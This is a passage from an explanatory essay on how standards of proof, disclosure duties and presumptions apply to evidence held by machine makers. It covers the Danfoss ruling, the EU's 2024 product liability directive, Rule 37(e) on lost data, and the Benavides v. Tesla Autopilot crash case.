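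Kaplow's approach suits a legislature deciding how strictly to enforce a speed limit better than a jury deciding whether a man committed murder. The defendant has a strong claim to be judged on what he did, and it would be unjust to convict him on weaker evidence just because murders like this one are easy to deter. Not all economists think the ordinary standard is misguided. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) finds that the more-likely-than-not standard can, but does not always, give people the right incentives to take care when it is combined with rules excluding some evidence.

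### Reasons to record, test and keep data

Parisi, Pi and Guerra (2022), in *Access to Evidence in Private International Law*, work out when a driver would pay $1,000 for a dashboard camera. He expects an accident with damages of $10,000, and he is equally likely to have been careful or negligent. The table shows how the camera would change his chance of being held liable under four legal rules.

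| Legal rule | If he was negligent | If he was careful | Camera's value to him, less its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed careful, must hand over recordings | 40% to 80% | 20% to 10% | Loses $2,500 |
| Presumed careful, may keep them private | Stays at 40% | 20% to 10% | Loses $500 |
| Presumed negligent, must hand over recordings | 70% to 90% | 50% to 20% | Loses $500 |
| Presumed negligent, may keep them private | Stays at 70% | 50% to 20% | Gains $500 |

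The values in the last column account for the 50% chance that the driver was negligent. Parisi and colleagues leave that chance out of their calculations, so they find him indifferent in the two middle cases, but the ranking is the same. A presumption against the driver makes the camera worth more to him, and a duty to hand over recordings makes it worth less.

Hospitals seem to have reacted similarly. Miller and Tucker (*Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology*, 2012) found that hospitals were a third less likely to adopt electronic medical records after their states made such records easier to use in court. Guerra and Parisi (*Investing in Private Evidence*, 2022) conclude that letting people keep their recordings private would bring more evidence to court. They point to Europe, where parties have less access to each other's files, dashboard cameras are common and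 many insurers give discounts for them. This comparison is weaker evidence than the hospital study because Europe and the US differ in many other ways.

They understate a drawback of privacy. A driver who can choose whether to disclose a recording will show it when it clears him and withhold it when it does not, so the extra evidence is one-sided. Courts can correct for this by drawing an inference from the missing recording. Hay and Spier give the example of a defendant known to have a reliable videotape of the event. If he does not produce it, the court should conclude that it shows he was at fault, however high the standard of proof.

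That inference also removes the reason to destroy data. In the first row of the table, a negligent driver who secretly erases the recording cuts his chance of losing from 80 to 40 percent, which is worth $4,000. If the court assumes the missing recording was unfavorable to him, he gains nothing by erasing it.

The strength of the inference from a missing recording depends on how often honest people lose data. Suppose that 5 percent of recordings disappear by accident and that negligent drivers erase 90 percent of the rest. A missing recording is then about 18 times more probable if the driver was negligent. If the camera routinely overwrites half of all recordings before anybody asks for them, the ratio falls to about two. A firm could therefore weaken the inference by setting its system to overwrite everything quickly, or avoid it entirely by never recording. The inference works best alongside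 a duty or presumption that gives the firm a reason to record.

A strict admissibility test affects the people who build and buy machines. Police have a reason to demand test results before they buy a program if judges will exclude its output for poor testing. If judges treat poor testing only as a matter of weight, a party may lose nothing by using an untested program, because jurors may not notice. Exclusion may also improve how jurors use the remaining evidence. *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Persico, Lester and Visschers, 2012) shows that when studying evidence takes effort, excluding a weak item can lead jurors to study a stronger one.

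*Statistical evidence and the problem of robust litigation* adds that genuine evidence can mislead when the party offering it knows much more than the court. For example, a detective might run a dozen face searches and reveal only the one that produced a match. But if a strict test applies only to machine evidence and is too expensive to meet, prosecutors may turn to eyewitnesses or to analysts working by eye, whose error rates nobody has to prove.

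### Objections to verdicts as probabilities

The calculations above need a prior, and courts have no accepted way to choose one. If the presumption of innocence meant prior odds of zero, no evidence could justify a conviction, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. If it means that the defendant is no more suspect than anyone else, someone has to decide whether to compare the defendant with the population of a street, a city or a country. In *R v Adams* (1996), the English Court of Appeal disapproved of a defence expert's attempt to lead jurors through Bayes' theorem, partly because jurors are supposed to weigh evidence by common sense, not by a formula.

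Probabilities also fit badly with how the law divides up a case. Suppose a claimant has to prove both that a recording is genuine and that the man in it was negligent, and each is 70 percent probable. Judges usually tell jurors to decide each point separately, so she wins. But if the two points are independent, the chance that both are true is only 49 percent. A defender of probabilities can reply that the whole claim should have to pass 50 percent, but that would make a claim harder to win just because it has more parts.

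A single probability also does not show how much is unknown. Evidence that strongly supports a claim and evidence that barely bears on it can both produce a probability of 60 percent. The theory of belief functions addresses this by allowing some belief to remain uncommitted. A decision-maker might have 30 percent belief that the machine was faulty, 10 percent that it was not, and 60 percent assigned to neither, and would then compare the 30 with the 10. This distinguishes a case with little evidence from one with balanced evidence, but it also lets a party win a civil case on little evidence, so it would still need some rule about completeness.

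Many people also object on moral grounds to convicting someone because the odds are 10 to 1, since a court that convicts is declaring that the defendant committed the crime. At that threshold, one in eleven of the people convicted on evidence that only just met it would be innocent. But some innocent people will be convicted under any standard short of certainty, and declining to state a number does not reduce how many.

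The objections are stronger against asking jurors to calculate the probability of guilt than against using the arithmetic to check an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes how probability theory exposes common mistakes, such as the prosecutor's fallacy, in which someone treats the chance that an innocent person would match as the chance that the defendant is innocent. Thompson and colleagues use Bayes' theorem in the same way and leave open whether anyone should explain it to juries. A judge can see, without calculating a probability of guilt, that a laboratory should have to give its error rate as well as the rarity of the profile when a case is built on a database match.

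## When the party with the machine also holds the data

In a civil case, the person harmed usually has the legal burden of proving that a product was defective, that software made a mistake or that an employer discriminated, yet the defendant often holds the logs that would settle the question. Economists would often give the burden to whoever can produce the evidence more cheaply, but legislatures and courts rarely go that far. They usually ask the claimant to show something first and then require the defendant to answer.

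### A pay system that nobody could follow

The Danish manufacturer Danfoss paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for flexibility, training and length of service. Employees did not know how the company calculated the supplements. A study of 157 workers found that the men earned 6.85 percent more than the women on average, but the women could not tell which supplements they had missed or why.

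In the *Danfoss* case (1989), the European Court of Justice held that if an employer's pay system is opaque and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a fairly large group, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. Danfoss would therefore have to explain how it applied its pay criteria. Because the ruling shifts the legal burden, an employer loses if its explanation leaves the court undecided. The EU has since written this approach into its directives on discrimination at work.

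Suppose a hiring program shortlists 60 of 300 men (20 percent) and 30 of 250 women (12 percent). If the program treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1 percent of the time. A rejected woman could probably use these figures to make the employer explain the program, without knowing anything about its code.

Claimants have difficulty getting the figures they need to show discrimination. In 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of Galina Meister, a software developer whom a German company had rejected twice. It held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, but that a refusal to give any information could count towards a presumption of discrimination.

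In 2020 a court in Bologna considered a Deliveroo program that ranked couriers and let the highest-ranked choose their shifts first. The program marked down couriers who missed a booked shift without cancelling early, even if they were ill or on strike. Deliveroo did not show in detail how the program worked, and the court found it discriminatory. In Amsterdam, a Black student named Robin Pocornie said that exam-monitoring software had trouble detecting her face. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination. Her university then produced an analysis of the software's logs, and in 2023 the Institute accepted that her skin colour had not caused her difficulties.

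### The EU's new rules on defective products

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is the main change for people injured by machines, whom discrimination law does not help. It replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability rules and expressly counts software as a product. Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier.

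Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. The defendant can also ask for the claimant's evidence.

Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove.

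| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
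| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Suppose a robot lawnmower leaves a lawn and injures a neighbour. She shows where it went and asks for its sensor logs. If the maker refuses to disclose them, the court presumes a defect. If the maker hands over the logs and a neural network that nobody can interpret, she can rely on the last row. She would have to argue that proof is too difficult, but under the recitals (Council of the EU, 2024) she need not prove the difficulty or explain how the AI works. She would still have to show that a defect was likely.

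The last row matters most in countries with a demanding standard of proof in civil cases. A German court normally requires practical certainty, so "likely" is a meaningfully lower standard. An Irish court already decides on the balance of probabilities, so the claimant gains little unless "likely" means something less than that.

The maker can rebut every presumption, for example by using the logs to show that the mower worked properly and that somebody had moved the boundary wire. The directive does not state how strong the rebuttal must be. Under the German code of civil procedure, a party who faces a legal presumption normally has to prove the opposite, so raising a doubt would not be enough. The maker can also dispute that proof was so difficult.

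Under Article 11, the maker can avoid liability by proving certain defences, for example that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It can usually also avoid liability if the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software under its control, including a missing safety update.

A maker may also have no logs to disclose. If the law required the product to record its operation and it could not, under the recitals that counts as a breach of a safety rule, so the court would presume a defect. If no law required logging, the presumption for non-disclosure does not help the claimant, because the maker has nothing to disclose. She could still rely on an obvious malfunction. American courts sometimes allow a similar presumption. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103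 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded.

The directive covers only injury to people, damage to private property and loss of private data. A subpostmaster whose accounts showed a false shortfall could not claim under it, because her loss was financial.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their laws. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law to fit it as far as they can, and she might also claim damages from the state. The old rules continue to govern products first sold before 9 December 2026, so courts will apply both sets of rules for years. A correction published in May 2026 made clear that the new rules cover products first sold on 9 December itself.

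### The AI directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It could have covered harm that the product rules leave out, such as discrimination or a company's financial losses.

The proposal would have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. If the defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Suppose a claimant established a breach and showed that the AI's output had harmed her. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would have presumed that it did. For systems that were not high-risk, the court would have presumed this link only if it was excessively difficult to prove.

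In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Critics had argued that the new product rules and the AI Act made it unnecessary. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the debate's revival to recent incidents involving AI agents and includes an interview with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. Lawmakers are split over bringing the rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

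The withdrawn proposal would have filled only part of the gap. If an AI bookkeeping tool misstated a small firm's accounts, the firm could not use the product rules because it is not a natural person. Under the proposal, the firm could have sued, but it probably would have had no right to the tool's logs because bookkeeping is not a high-risk use.

### When the data are gone

US civil procedure already gives claimants broad access to the other side's files. It is harder to decide what should happen when a company has lost them. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, explains that before 2015 some federal courts let jurors assume that evidence lost through simple negligence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, while others required intent.

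Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure now governs lost electronic data. It applies when a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve data that it should have kept for a current or expected lawsuit, and the lost data cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm. The party must have intended to deprive its opponent of the data before the judge may presume that they were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against that party.

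The claimant has to prove intent on the balance of probabilities. In *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, 2022), the judge explained that a claimant who does so need not also show that the loss harmed her case, because a party who destroys data on purpose probably knew the data would help the other side.

Intent is hard to prove. In a suit against the car parts retailer AutoZone, a U.S. District Court found that the company had lost evidence and harmed the plaintiff's case, but not intentionally, so it ordered only the milder measures. The law firm Sidley describes a similar result in Meta's 2022 case against BrandTotal, which had collected data from Meta's sites and permanently deleted some of it.

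A company that destroys enough evidence can still lose the case outright. WeRide, a self-driving car start-up, sued a rival, AllRide, for stealing its secrets. The night before a hearing, AllRide disclosed that it had left automatic deletion on for its email server, which had wiped the whole company's older emails. The judge also found that its staff had switched to a messaging app that deletes messages automatically. According to Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020), he struck out AllRide's defence and entered judgment by default.

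The rule protects companies that make honest mistakes, but a claimant needs evidence of what the company's employees were thinking, and the company holds that evidence too. The text of the EU's presumption for failing to disclose evidence does not require intent, so the presumption would apply to a company that still had the data and was merely careless in looking for them.

### What a car records

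Most new cars contain an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. US rules have required at least five seconds of speed, accelerator and brake data from before the impact, at two readings a second. In December 2024 the US road safety regulator adopted a rule raising this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. The EU has required a recorder in all new cars since July 2024.

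A crash recorder shows what the car did but not necessarily whether a person or a computer was driving. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping therefore requires cars to log each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. German law requires cars with advanced automated driving to store the time and position whenever control passes between the driver and the system. If an accident victim needs those data for a claim, the car's owner must arrange for her to get them.

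Neither record shows what the car's cameras detected. When a claimant argues that the system should have detected a pedestrian, the most important data are usually on the manufacturer's servers.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla.

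According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car's Autopilot computer packs the data its systems recorded into a "snapshot" after a crash and sends it to Tesla. Tesla can turn the snapshot into a video of what the car detected and its planned actions. The plaintiffs began requesting this data in May 2023. Tesla replied that it had searched its indexes by computer number and trip number, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot.

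In 2024 the plaintiffs got the car's computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker who studies Tesla computers, working from a copy, found the snapshot within minutes. The car had marked it for deletion. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash, so the company had been holding it for more than five years.

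The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against it, or at least to treat the defect as proved. They relied on Rule 37(b), which covers disobeying court orders. Rule 37(e), which covers lost electronic data, would not have applied because the data had survived. In April 2025 she found that Tesla had been negligent but was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy anything. Because the plaintiffs had the data three months before trial, she ordered Tesla only to pay the costs its failure had caused.

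The plaintiffs therefore went to trial with the ordinary burden of proving that the car was defective or that Tesla had failed to warn drivers. Both sides relied on the recovered data. The video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. Tesla's lawyer said this proved that McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs said the car had detected the danger and failed to warn him.

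At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second, so a warning at 170 feet would have given McGee less than two seconds. But the plaintiffs said that radar data, which Tesla produced late, showed the car detecting the SUV from more than 350 feet away. A warning at that distance would have given him nearly four seconds, enough for an alert driver to brake hard. The data therefore bore directly on whether a warning could have helped.

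In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million.

Tesla (2025) then asked for a new trial, partly because the jury had heard so much about the missing data. It argued that how a company handles data after a crash cannot make a car defective. The judge had ruled the evidence irrelevant to punitive damages but had let the plaintiffs argue that it showed Tesla knew the car was at fault. Tesla's objection has some merit, because the plaintiffs' argument assumes that Tesla hid the data on purpose, which the judge had not found. But jurors may draw their own conclusions, and they had heard a Tesla engineer testify that somebody had probably deleted the company's central copy.

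Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the case as pending.

If the plaintiffs had not recovered the computers, the law would probably have helped them very little. They could not have shown that Tesla had received a snapshot, so a judge would have had no grounds for sanctions under Rule 37(e). The EU's presumption would have had the same problem, because a court that believed Tesla would have had no reason to think it was failing to disclose anything. The hacker says that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

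Other judges have been tougher on Tesla. In a different Florida crash case, the company twice handed over documents without the reports the court had ordered, then produced 123,000 pages four days before the sanctions hearing. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla for deliberately disregarding his orders. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that a family in another Florida case has asked for judgment against the company, alleging that it repeatedly refused to hand over its test records.

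### The manufacturers' objections

Manufacturers object that storing and searching data is expensive. This is a fair objection to a request for everything a company has ever recorded, and Article 9 allows for it by limiting disclosure to what is proportionate. The objection is much weaker when the request is for data from one known crash. Tesla's system had already collected the snapshot automatically, but the plaintiffs had to pay experts to find it.

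Companies also fear losing trade secrets, as the makers of DNA software do in criminal cases. Under the EU directive, a judge can restrict who sees a document, close part of a hearing or order a redacted version. These measures address most of the concern, but they can make disclosure less useful to a claimant who has no expert to review the material under those restrictions.

The most serious objection is that easier proof will make companies pay for harm they did not cause. Suppose the evidence in each of 100 cases makes a defect 60 percent likely. As in the Blue Bus case, a court that always finds for the claimant makes fewer mistakes than one that never does, but about 40 makers pay when they should not. A maker with good logs can often show that it is one of the 40. A small firm that kept few records because no law required them is less able to do so.

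Tesla also argues in its motion that large awards discourage innovation. Stanciuc quotes a Green member of the European Parliament, who answers, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". This does not fully address Tesla's argument, which is mainly about punitive damages and a car that met the industry standards of its day. But punitive damages are a separate issue from the burden of proof. The EU directive changes who must prove what, and it provides for compensation only.
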